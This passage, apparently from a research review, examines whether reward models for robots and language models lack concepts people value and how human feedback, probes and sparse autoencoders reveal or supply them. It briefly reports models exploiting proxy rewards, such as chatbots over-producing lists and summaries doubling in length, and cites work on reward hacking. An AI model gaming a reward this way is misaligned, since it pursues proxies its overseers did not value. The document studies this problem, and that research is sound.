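In the third case, distance to the laptop acted as a proxy feature. The robot found an explanation that fitted well, so it had no sign that a feature was missing. Some of the participants' paths avoided their bodies but passed close to the laptop. These paths broke the correlation between the two distances, so β stayed low when the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations. Without those paths, the robot could not have detected the missing feature.

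The fourth case shows the opposite error. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best demonstration by its measure was one that dropped the cup to table height at once. Most people lowered it gradually, which made their demonstrations look poor even though the robot had the right feature. According to the paper, its method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

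It also warns that detection gets harder as the learner's model becomes more expressive. With enough features, some set of weights will explain almost any single demonstration, and only many varied demonstrations can rule out the wrong weights. This is a serious problem for language models, which have thousands of features.

### Missing or poorly taught?

A robot can also have the right feature but learn the wrong weight for it because its teacher was attending to something else. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and is careful about the laptop, but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot has a feature for that distance, but the demonstrations are misleading about how much it matters.

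Their method sorts a set of candidate features into three groups: well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It uses an earlier technique based on the variance of features in the demonstrations, plus a language model that filters out irrelevant features. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the person to compare pairs of paths, choosing the pairs whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

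In simulation, Merker and colleagues compared this method with a standard one that chooses questions the same way but treats the demonstrations as equally reliable on all features. They measured the true reward of the paths each method ranked highest. The new method's largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where a robot carried a utensil near a stove. The two poorly taught features in that case were distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. Across all 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features, the average advantage was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

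Twelve people then answered ten questions per task in a simulated coffee-carrying scene. Starting from the corrected beliefs significantly improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001), and so did telling people what to focus on (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). Each helped more when combined with the other. However, the researchers told the system which features had been taught well and which poorly, so the study did not test whether it could work this out itself. In the simulations, the system made its own diagnosis and sometimes classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught. It then discarded good information and needed more questions to recover it.

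The method cannot discover a feature outside the candidate set, and the way it chooses questions steers it away from evidence that one is missing. If two paths differ only in a missing concept, every set of weights predicts an even split between them. The answer cannot change the robot's beliefs, so the robot gives the question no value. An outside observer could learn a lot from asking it, because ten people all choosing the same path would be a 1 in 512 coincidence under any weights the robot could have.

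### From pushes to comparisons

A single comparison between two answers cannot show that a reward model lacks a concept, because any surprising choice can be explained as noise. Unlike a push, a choice has no direction or strength, so we cannot judge it by how efficiently it achieves something.

Many comparisons together can show that a reward model fits poorly. In the Bradley-Terry model, the overall size of the score differences serves as β. When no combination of features predicts people's choices well, training produces small score differences and predictions near one half. But careless choices or disagreement between people can have the same effect.

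The length example from the previous section shows how hard these are to tell apart. The encoder represented only length, raters cared only about accuracy, and the long answer won 72.8% of comparisons. That figure would be the same if all raters had a slight preference for long answers and chose noisily, or if 72.8% of raters always chose the long answer and the rest always chose the short one. A reward model that represents only length cannot distinguish the three cases, however many pairs it sees. Asking about the same pair twice can:

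| Why the long answer wins 72.8% of the time | Two raters agree on a pair | One rater gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy matters, but the encoder lacks it | 79% | 79% |
| Everyone slightly prefers length and chooses noisily | 60% | 60% |
| Raters have fixed, opposite preferences | 60% | 100% |

(These figures assume that any noise is independent each time.)

In the first row, raters agree with each other more often than length alone can explain, so they must also be responding to something else in the answers. Agreement of 79% implies that a model with the missing concept could predict 88% of choices instead of 73%. This 15-point gap corresponds to what Dong and colleagues call embedding loss. Developers could estimate it by collecting several judgements of each pair.

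Even then, the test cannot identify the concept. Probes are needed to determine whether the concept is absent from the encoder, hard to extract or merely unused. Real data will also mix all three causes, and hidden context, such as a user's income, can look like disagreement. The test detects nothing if length and accuracy always coincide in the training pairs.

### Ensembles with the same gap

Developers rarely have repeated judgements for every pair, so they often estimate uncertainty from the reward model instead. A 2026 survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, describes two main approaches. One predicts a range of rewards for each answer, with a wider range where the human data is more ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty). The other estimates uncertainty about the model's parameters (epistemic uncertainty).

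Both approaches can fail to detect a missing concept. In the length example, the first would attribute the problem to ambiguous human judgements, although raters mostly agree on each pair. The second would show uncertainty shrinking almost to zero as data accumulated, even though the model's weight on length was wrong.

Developers most often estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This works only if the models make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far this is true. They pretrained five versions of T5, an early language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the versions differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they saw. They then fine-tuned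 each version five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. They differed when one model picked the best of several answers and the others scored its picks. Models with the same pretraining as the picker gave these answers higher scores than models with different pretraining did, so shared pretraining had given them some of the same errors. The gap did not disappear in larger models.

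Ensembles with varied pretraining worked better than those with shared pretraining. On a summarisation task, answers picked by an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the original system's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same human preferences scored the answers, so these figures may be too favourable.

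Some errors appeared in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against an ensemble with varied pretraining, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and omitted numbers when it was trained for factual consistency. The members of each ensemble all scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to reveal the errors. This would be expected if all the members had learned the same proxy features, although the experiment did not test which concepts they lacked.

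*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, includes two that save compute by keeping the language model fixed and estimating uncertainty only in the reward head. If the fixed model gives two answers the same features, every head scores them equally, so an ensemble of heads cannot disagree about which is better. Methods that adjust the language model did better when they started from a general-purpose model. The fixed methods gained most from starting with a model already trained on preferences, and no method performed best in every case.

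*RewardUQ* judges methods partly by calibration: predictions made with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. Calibration does not reveal missing concepts. The length-only model, for example, is perfectly calibrated on its training distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead measures prediction error on the half of the test cases where a method's estimated uncertainty is lowest. That check would also miss a gap that affected the training and test data in the same way.

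Combining the two kinds of uncertainty does not reliably reveal a missing concept either. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures both disagreement within an ensemble and variation among human annotators, and lowers confidence in an action accordingly. It explicitly assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by a function of this uncertainty. A missing concept can break that assumption. If raters in the length example always chose the accurate answer, they would agree on every pair, and with enough data the length-only models in an ensemble would agree with one another too. Both measures would be close to zero even though the models rewarded length, which the raters did not value.

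## Can human feedback teach the missing concept?

Human feedback can teach a reward model a missing concept, as long as the model's inputs contain the information the concept depends on. Teaching it through ordinary comparisons takes a lot of feedback. People can teach a concept faster by giving feedback about that concept alone, but they have to know what is missing. Developers can also have the model learn a broad set of features from many people in advance, then fit it to each new person's values with a few comparisons.

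### Learning a concept from comparisons

If developers train the encoder as well as the reward head, a flexible encoder can learn a feature it lacked, given enough varied comparisons. Training changes the encoder to reduce the loss, and in the length example a feature for accuracy would cut the average loss from 0.585 to 0.365.

Robotics researchers have built systems on this principle. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes a robot that learns both new nonlinear features and the feature weights from people's choices between paths. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) removes the need for predefined features, so a robot isn't limited to the wrong ones.

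Learning a concept from comparisons is difficult because each choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and a noisy choice provides less. A rater who picks the accurate answer 88% of the time provides about 0.47 bits per comparison. Identifying one concept among a million candidates takes about 20 bits, or more than 40 such comparisons even with ideal pairs. Real pairs are much less informative. In the length example, only the 20% of pairs in which the short answer is accurate help distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for length.

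A neural network also has far more than a million candidate features, because it could turn almost any function of its input into one. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) points out that when robots learn from raw measurements, many reward functions explain the same human input, and the more measurements there are, the more input people must supply to rule out the wrong ones.

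### New features or new weights?

It is unclear how often preference training creates new features in a language model rather than changing how the model uses existing ones. One way to investigate is with a crosscoder, a network that learns a single list of features for the model before and after training, along with how strongly each feature contributes to each version's internal state. A feature that contributes only to the trained version may be new.

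In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied this method to three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, each trained with six preference methods. In every case, most of the original features remained after training, though many of them were strengthened, weakened or rotated. Some features appeared only after training, and these were more common in Qwen3-4B than in the other two models.

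These changes only sometimes made preferences easier to detect. Linear probes became better at separating preferred from rejected answers after training with KTO and GRPO, and stayed about the same after PPO and SimPO. After DPO and ORPO, they became worse in two of the three models. In one of those cases, ORPO had damaged the model generally, cutting Llama-3.2-3B's score on a chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12.

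The study may underestimate how many features preference training can create, because the researchers trained small add-on matrices in the attention layers instead of all the parameters and started from models that already followed instructions. But crosscoders can make shared features look exclusive to one version, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the features that seem new may have existed before training. The models were also policies, and a reward model trained only to score answers might change differently.

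Two other papers suggest that this kind of training changes models less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning gave models many features unique to them, while reinforcement learning mostly kept the shared features and reweighted them. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO changes few of a model's parameters, while supervised fine-tuning spreads its changes widely. The DPO result is weaker evidence because changing a few parameters could still create a new feature.

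Preference training therefore seems to rely mostly on features a model already has. A direct test would start with a model shown to lack a particular concept and check whether training on comparisons creates it. These studies instead measured overall changes in features or parameters.

### Teaching a feature by hand

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, people teach the robot the missing concept directly. For example, a robot arm carries a cup over someone's laptop, and the person pushes the arm away. The robot then estimates β, the previous section's measure of how well its features explain the push. If β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

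She does this with feature traces. To teach distance from the laptop, she places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable. She repeats this in other directions and at other heights. Each trace is a series of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the feature should steadily weaken.

The robot trains a small neural network φ to give each state a feature value between 0 and 1. Any two states in a trace form a comparison, in which the earlier state should have the higher value. Because people's movements are imperfect, the robot treats this as a probability, using the Bradley-Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards:

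P(s has more of the feature than s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)).

It also adds ties between the starting points of different traces, and between their end points, so that the values are comparable across traces. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 741 ordered pairs, and ten traces give 7,410. These pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than 7,410 separate judgements. But they all concern the same feature, and the person only has to move the arm ten times.

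The robot then adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero. It returns to the push it could not explain and updates its weights in the usual way. The push changes the new feature's value, so the robot now learns to keep away from the laptop.

### Traces against demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues compared this method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to infer a reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, the robot had one relevant and one irrelevant feature but lacked a second relevant one. The missing feature was distance from the laptop in one task, from the table in another, and from a person in the third, where the robot had to leave more space in front of the person than at the side.

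The researchers tried to make the comparison fair. They gave the inverse reinforcement learning network the known features as well as the raw measurements, and they chose demonstrations to be as informative as possible. The demonstrations were also longer than the traces, averaging 61 states.

They checked the learned rewards on 10,000 states from across the robot's reach, many of them far from the training data. The rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). Their error fell as the number of traces grew, but adding demonstrations did not consistently improve the results. The paths the robot planned using the rewards learned with traces also scored better on the true reward (F(1,596) = 14.98, p = 0.0001).

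According to Bobu and colleagues, demonstrations may do worse because the robot has to learn from them both which features matter and how to trade them off. Good demonstrations also avoid bad states, so the robot learns little about those states, whereas a trace can start in a bad state.

Twelve people new to the method then taught the three missing features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features had much lower error than untrained ones (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from features taught by experts (p = 0.0964), though a study this small could easily miss a difference. Rewards built on the participants' features were more accurate than those from inverse reinforcement learning, even though inverse reinforcement learning used expert demonstrations on a real arm (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001).

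The participants taught only the features, and experts supplied the corrections that determined the weights. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify a missing feature themselves.

Proxy features can also be a problem here. When the network received both the positions of objects and the orientation of the robot's hand, it sometimes relied on accidental correlations between them. So for the main experiments, the researchers gave it only the kind of measurement each feature required. An automatic rule for choosing between position and orientation was right about 85% of the time.

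### Asking for reasons

People can also explain their choices. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of someone choosing between mushrooms. An ordinary comparison shows which mushroom she prefers but not whether she chose it for its colour, shape or smell. With the paper's method, she also says which mushroom is better on each feature and which features mattered to her.

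The method assumes that any feature she doesn't mention was irrelevant to her choice. Suppose mushroom A has feature values (0, 1) and mushroom B has (10, 2), and she prefers A because of the first feature, which might be poison content. She should also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1), so the method adds that comparison to the training data. With six features, a person who mentions only one could provide up to 31 extra comparisons.

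In simulations, this combination learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than comparisons alone. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. The combination also outperformed comparisons alone when GPT-4 converted real descriptions of flight preferences into lists of relevant features.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, assigned 12 to each of three types of question, and gave each person 30 mushroom pairs to judge according to assigned preferences. The full method again produced the most accurate rewards. People who used it did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms (p = 0.41), or find it significantly harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.43). People who compared every feature but gave no description did take longer (p = 0.03) and find it harder (p = 0.02). With groups this small, a modest increase in effort for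 the full method could have gone undetected.

The method assumes that the reward model already represents the features people mention, so it helps most when the model has a concept but doesn't use it. If the concept is missing, an explanation can still prevent the model from rewarding a proxy.

In the length example, suppose raters explain that they chose answers for their accuracy. Developers can infer that length was irrelevant and add a copy of each comparison with the lengths swapped. The long answer wins 72.8% of the original comparisons and 27.2% of the copies, or half overall, so the model's weight on length falls to 0. The model still can't recognise accuracy.

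Swapping features is harder in real text than in a list of mushroom properties. Peng and colleagues give the example of swapping the toxicity of two answers without changing anything else.

### Features that depend on context

Some concepts combine several things that a robot already measures. For example, distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is off. A linear reward head, which adds up weighted features, cannot express this using separate features for distance and heat, because the weight on distance would have to change with the heat.

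In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) use human feedback to train calibrated features, which adjust the value of an original feature based on the robot's full state. For example, a calibrated feature for distance from a stove should give the same value at every distance when the stove is cold. To train a calibrated feature, people compare two states and say which one respects the feature better, or that the two are equal. Unlike an ordinary comparison, this judgment concerns only one feature and ignores how much the person cares about it overall. The robot then uses the calibrated features to learn a linear reward from ordinary comparisons.

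The researchers compared this method with neural networks that learned their features from ordinary comparisons, using one to 50 sets of preferences. All methods received the same number of questions for learning features. In simulations where context affected one feature, calibrated features gave up to 15% better accuracy when the reward was learned from only five to ten comparisons. They could match the other methods with a tenth as many of these comparisons. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

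However, the simulated robot did not fully learn the stove example. The researchers chose states at random from a continuous range, which left too few examples of some conditions. The calibrated features therefore still mattered when the stove was off or the cup was empty, when they should have been irrelevant.

Twelve people then taught a simulated robot how their own preferences about distance depended on context, answering 100 questions for each of two features. They rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones after only 25 questions (p < 0.05). Ratings improved again at 50 questions, then levelled off. For distance from a person while the robot carried a utensil, six participants had broadly the same preference and the other six had five variations between them. A feature taught by one person may therefore need adjusting for another.

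### Learning features from many people

Developers can reduce the work for each new user by learning a set of features from other people first. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give everyone the same features φ but each person h their own weights w_h:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

During training, the model receives an anonymous ID for the rater who made each choice, and it learns φ and all the raters' weights together. For a new user, it keeps φ fixed and fits only that user's weights, which is a simple calculation that needs few examples. Nobody has to explain their criteria.

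The labels matter because opposite preferences cancel out when developers pool them. Suppose half of raters like formal answers and half dislike them. Formal answers then win 50% of the pooled comparisons, so recognising formality would not help the model predict the results. The labels reveal the hidden context by showing which choices came from the same person. The model can then use formality to predict each person's choices, so training favours learning that feature.

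The paper also shows why the number of raters matters. Suppose m raters each judge n pairs. For any given model and a large number of raters, its average loss in the training data differs from its loss across the whole population by at most roughly

√(2 ln(2/δ) · (V_within/n + V_between) / m),

with probability at least 1 − δ. V_within is the average variance of the loss within one person's choices, and V_between is the variance of the average loss between people. More judgements per rater reduce only the first variance term, while more raters reduce both. If the two variances are equal, this formula gives a bound about seven times larger for 10 raters with 100 judgements each than for 1,000 raters with one judgement each. In practice the model also needs several judgements from a person before it can fit that person's weights.

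To test the approach, Barreto and colleagues created artificial raters that each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They trained Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, on about 61,000 pairs of answers, without specifying the properties. After ten choices from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices.

The researchers also fitted individual weights to features that a standard reward model had learned without rater labels. This worked no better than giving everyone the same reward. The features that predict average preferences were apparently too few, or of the wrong kind, to capture individual preferences.

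In a more realistic test, existing reward models trained on human preferences took the place of users. The new method matched or significantly beat the alternatives in most cases. The test excluded pairs on which nearly all these reward models agreed, so it focused on cases where personalisation could help.

### Values outside the feature set

A reward model can learn a new user's values only if some set of weights on its learned features can express them. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) likewise argues that the choice of features determines which rewards a robot can learn.

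The experiments with artificial raters did not test this limit, because every new user cared about the same 13 properties as the training raters and differed only in which ones they liked. Someone who cared about a fourteenth property would have been a harder case, because the training choices would not have trained the model to represent it. Fitting that person's weights would reward whichever known features happened to correlate with the missing one, much as the length-only model rewarded length. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for widely accepted goals such as safety and factual accuracy. That would help with concepts that developers anticipate and can measure.

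Unlabelled data can also broaden what a reward model represents. *GRAM* first trains a language model to write two different answers to each prompt, without being told which is better. It then trains the model on human preferences to pick the better of two answers. The first stage is meant to teach the model about the variety of possible answers before it learns which ones people prefer. For that stage, the researchers took 400,000 pairs of answers from a preference dataset and ignored the labels.

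On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this method with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11.0 points higher than an ordinary model with a reward head, and 5.1 points higher than a model that also wrote its verdicts but skipped the first stage. Part of the gain comes from label smoothing, which trains the model to be less than fully certain of each human choice. The paper describes label smoothing as critical. The scores do not show whether the first stage added any particular concept. For example, unlabelled answers could teach a model to distinguish formal answers from informal ones, but only feedback can show whether people care about the difference.

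### Must the teacher know what is missing?

One objection to teaching concepts directly is that the teacher must know which concept is missing and be able to demonstrate it. Bobu and colleagues partly agree, noting that a person might not know how to demonstrate an abstract concept such as comfort, and that rules with sharp boundaries could be tedious to teach.

They answer the first half of the objection by pointing out that the robot asks for traces only after someone has corrected it, and that a person who makes a correction presumably knows what she was trying to fix. This is plausible when the correction is about a cup above a laptop. It is less convincing when the robot has misread a clumsy push, since it may then ask her to teach a feature it already has.

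The robot can also do some of the teacher's work. Bobu and colleagues propose that it could train several versions of a feature and ask for new traces where they disagree, although they did not test this. Merker and colleagues' method directs people's attention to particular features, but only those on its candidate list. A designer can write that list, or a language model can propose it from a description of the task, so the teacher doesn't have to supply it. Any concept left off the list will still be missing.

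Learning features from many raters avoids the objection more fully, since people only have to choose between answers. But it again requires many comparisons, though they are spread over more people.

None of these replies helps if the teacher cannot perceive the concept at all. For a language model, a trace for accuracy might be several versions of one answer, each with one more factual error than the last. Someone who cannot tell true dates from false ones could not put existing answers in that order. If they had one answer they knew to be correct, they could still make a trace by adding errors to it, which is easier than finding errors in someone else's work.

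## Do large pretrained models already have the concepts people care about?

Large pretrained models seem to have many of the concepts people care about, including usable versions of truth and harm. But human feedback doesn't reliably train a reward model to use those concepts. The reward model can also keep biases from the language model it started as, even after training on tens of thousands of human choices.

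### The argument from prediction

People write about what is true, what is dangerous and what they would rather avoid, so representing those things helps a model predict what people write next. If pretraining has already produced these concepts, feedback only has to pick out the right ones.

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), a blog post by an independent alignment researcher, works through this argument in detail. It starts with the difficulty that a model can predict well without having a concept in a usable form. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people could predict anything they do, so it would contain their values in some form, but nobody could point to the part that corresponds to those values. The same is true of the trees in a simulated forest.

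Yet real networks often do represent trees simply, as the activity of one neuron or a direction across a few. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to someone across a field, because noise in between destroys that information. A network with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it predicts best by using summaries. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learning systems will therefore arrive at much the same concepts.

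Wentworth extends the argument from trees to values more tentatively. He argues that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple representation of human values. If they do, a system trained on feedback could score well by using that representation directly, but he puts the chance of this at only 10–20%. He gives the whole route about a 10% chance of working in the short term.

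A reward model needs only the concepts people use to make judgments, not a single representation of human values. But the argument assumes that the model has these concepts, that they are simple enough for a reward head to use, and that training leads the reward model to rely on them rather than on something else that fits the feedback.

### What probes have found

Probes give the most direct evidence that the concepts exist. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that researchers have used them to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, facts about the world, the truthfulness of statements, and the correct answer when the model had given a wrong one. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, the roughly 80% accuracy on mathematical reasoning held at every layer, after the researchers had compressed each layer to 50 numbers. Some of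 that accuracy may come from a proxy such as difficulty. Models get harder problems wrong more often, so a classifier that recognised only difficulty would also beat chance.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks, which test whether a probe has just memorised which words go with which label. Researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the new probe does nearly as well as the original, the original result is weak evidence that the model has the concept.

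Faulty data can distort results even more. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reran published code that learns people's preferences from a reward model's features, and got about 98% accuracy on new examples. But a formatting difference revealed the preferred answer in every pair, and the code used an arbitrary column of an internal matrix as the reward direction. Correcting both faults lowered accuracy to about 59%, no better than the original reward model.

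Even a sound probe doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, because activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never read (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). One way to check is to find the direction that encodes the concept, remove it from the activations, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Even a probe that is complex enough and trained on enough data can miss activations that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the activations for the objects, but swapping those activations between images changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately, but swapping had no effect. The middle-layer activations may have carried an intermediate signal rather than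 the count itself.

Asking a model questions can't replace using a probe to find out which concepts it has. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), base models answered multiple-choice questions about values before any further training and picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. The researchers excluded these answers from their analysis because the models had never learned the answer format.

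### Features without labels

A probe can only look for a concept that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a model's activations into a long list of features, and people work out afterwards what each one means. It turns an activation x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to correspond to something recognisable. Researchers identify what that is from the texts that activate the entry.

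Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, applied this to reward models. They trained two small Llama models on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety, then fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. For each feature, they compared its total activity in the chosen answers, h⁺, with its total in the rejected ones, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. The language model GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-ranked features were to safety. On a separate sample of 500 features, its ratings matched human ratings exactly more than 80% of the time. The researchers ended up with 32 safety features.

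These features can be hard to interpret. GPT-4o described the top-ranked one as capturing content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material. But its score was +0.59, and by the formula a positive score means that the feature was more active in the answers people chose. A minus sign may be missing from the paper, or the feature may respond to refusals that mention harmful material, and the label isn't enough to tell which.

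These features also don't show which concepts the models had before feedback, since both the reward models and the autoencoder were trained on safety comparisons. *SparseRM* (2025) examined Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chatbot model that had not been trained on the comparisons in question. One of the ten features that best separated preferred from rejected answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". Others responded to disagreement, joking and summarising. The paper takes four of the ten as evidence that the model distinguishes correct statements from incorrect ones. But a feature for joking could equally be a proxy for falsehood, because jokes are often false.

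### From having a concept to rewarding it

Researchers have only recently begun to trace which features a reward model's score depends on. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model so that each score can be traced to a few features. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) adapts existing tools to ordinary reward models and tests them on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B.

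A linear head computes r = w · h + b, where h is the final activation and w is the reward direction. Each layer adds something to h, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component (each of the 32 layers has two). By this measure, the last layers contribute the most. The last component ranked among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category that Nadaf lists.

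Nadaf then measured how much the score changes when a component's activations for the preferred answer are replaced by those for the rejected one. These changes didn't match how much each component contributed to the score. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean that both put the components in the same order. On one helpfulness pair, the last component contributed 5.60 points to the Skywork score, but swapping it had almost no effect, while swapping a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31. This test used only three pairs per model. A swap in the first layer also changes much of the input to the rest of the model, so a large effect there doesn't locate a concept either.

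To study particular concepts, Nadaf took the average difference between activations for texts with a property and texts without it, then compared that direction with w. An alignment of 1 means the same direction, and two random directions in this model would typically score within about 0.016 of zero. He also added each direction to the activations and measured the change in score. For Skywork:

| Concept | Alignment with the reward direction | Change in score per unit added |
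|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

The six directions probably share something besides the concepts they are named after, because confidence and hedging are near opposites but raise the score by similar amounts. Verbosity's higher score than helpfulness therefore may not mean that this reward model favors verbosity. The last column may not be independent evidence, since its figures are all 2.8 to 3.0 times the alignments beside them. This would happen if the added direction passed almost unchanged into the linear head.

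The directions also conflict with how Skywork scores actual text. Given pairs of answers that differed in length, confidence or flattery, it scored the longer, more confident and more flattering versions lower. That test used only two or three pairs per property, so the test may be wrong rather than the directions. In ArmoRM, no concept had an alignment above 0.080. Neither result is strong enough to establish which concepts these reward models use.

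### Can flawed feedback select the right concept?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested the optimistic argument in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, which included mistakes. If the large model already had a salient representation of the task, meaning one that is easy to bring out, the flawed labels might be enough to elicit it.

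They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. A student that gets 62% has recovered 10% of the gap between a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%.

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student model for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student.

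Students did much worse at reward modelling. On the comparisons OpenAI used for ChatGPT, they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training them to predict the text of the answers, without showing which answers people preferred, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Recovery reached 30–40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best point, but they used the correct labels to find it, which they acknowledge is cheating. They leave open why reward modelling is harder.

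Another of their experiments examined the model's features. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe of the original large model, trained on correct labels, averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%, so the final layer did not represent these tasks in a fully linear form. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Flawed feedback had made the right concept easier for a linear probe to detect, much as Kirichenko and colleagues found good bird features in a network that relied on backgrounds. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses small two-layer networks to study mathematically how training could bring out existing knowledge like this.

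Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The first is that their models had probably seen competent humans do similar tasks in the pretraining data, whereas a superhuman model may have knowledge that nobody has written down. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models pretrained without any labels, and those models still did much better than AlexNet. The second reason is that human mistakes may be especially easy for a model trained on human text to copy. All of these results are also for familiar data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests whether such gains persist when the kind of preference changes.

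### The true concept and the rater's version of it

A model that is good at predicting human writing represents both what is true and what people believe. Wentworth saw that this limits his own argument. It works only if the feedback is good enough to favour people's real values over most alternatives, but too noisy for the model to work out how it was produced. He warns that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

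Suppose raters try to pick the true answer, but a shared misconception misleads them on 5% of pairs, and they also slip at random 10% of the time. Their choices then match their beliefs 90% of the time and the truth 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). A Bayesian learner that has both concepts and starts from even odds would favour "what raters believe" over "what is true" by 100 to 1 after about 58 comparisons on average. If the misconception affected only 0.1% of pairs, this would take about 2,600 comparisons. Preference datasets often have tens of thousands, which would usually be enough in either case.

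Real training doesn't start with truth and raters' beliefs equally likely to be learned. If truth is much easier for the model to use, training may settle on truth and end before the model learns to predict raters' mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the student was much more capable than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before it had gone through the data once, as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones. That is encouraging, but the students' pretraining had given them little reason to represent the errors of small language models, whereas pretraining does give models reason to represent people's errors.

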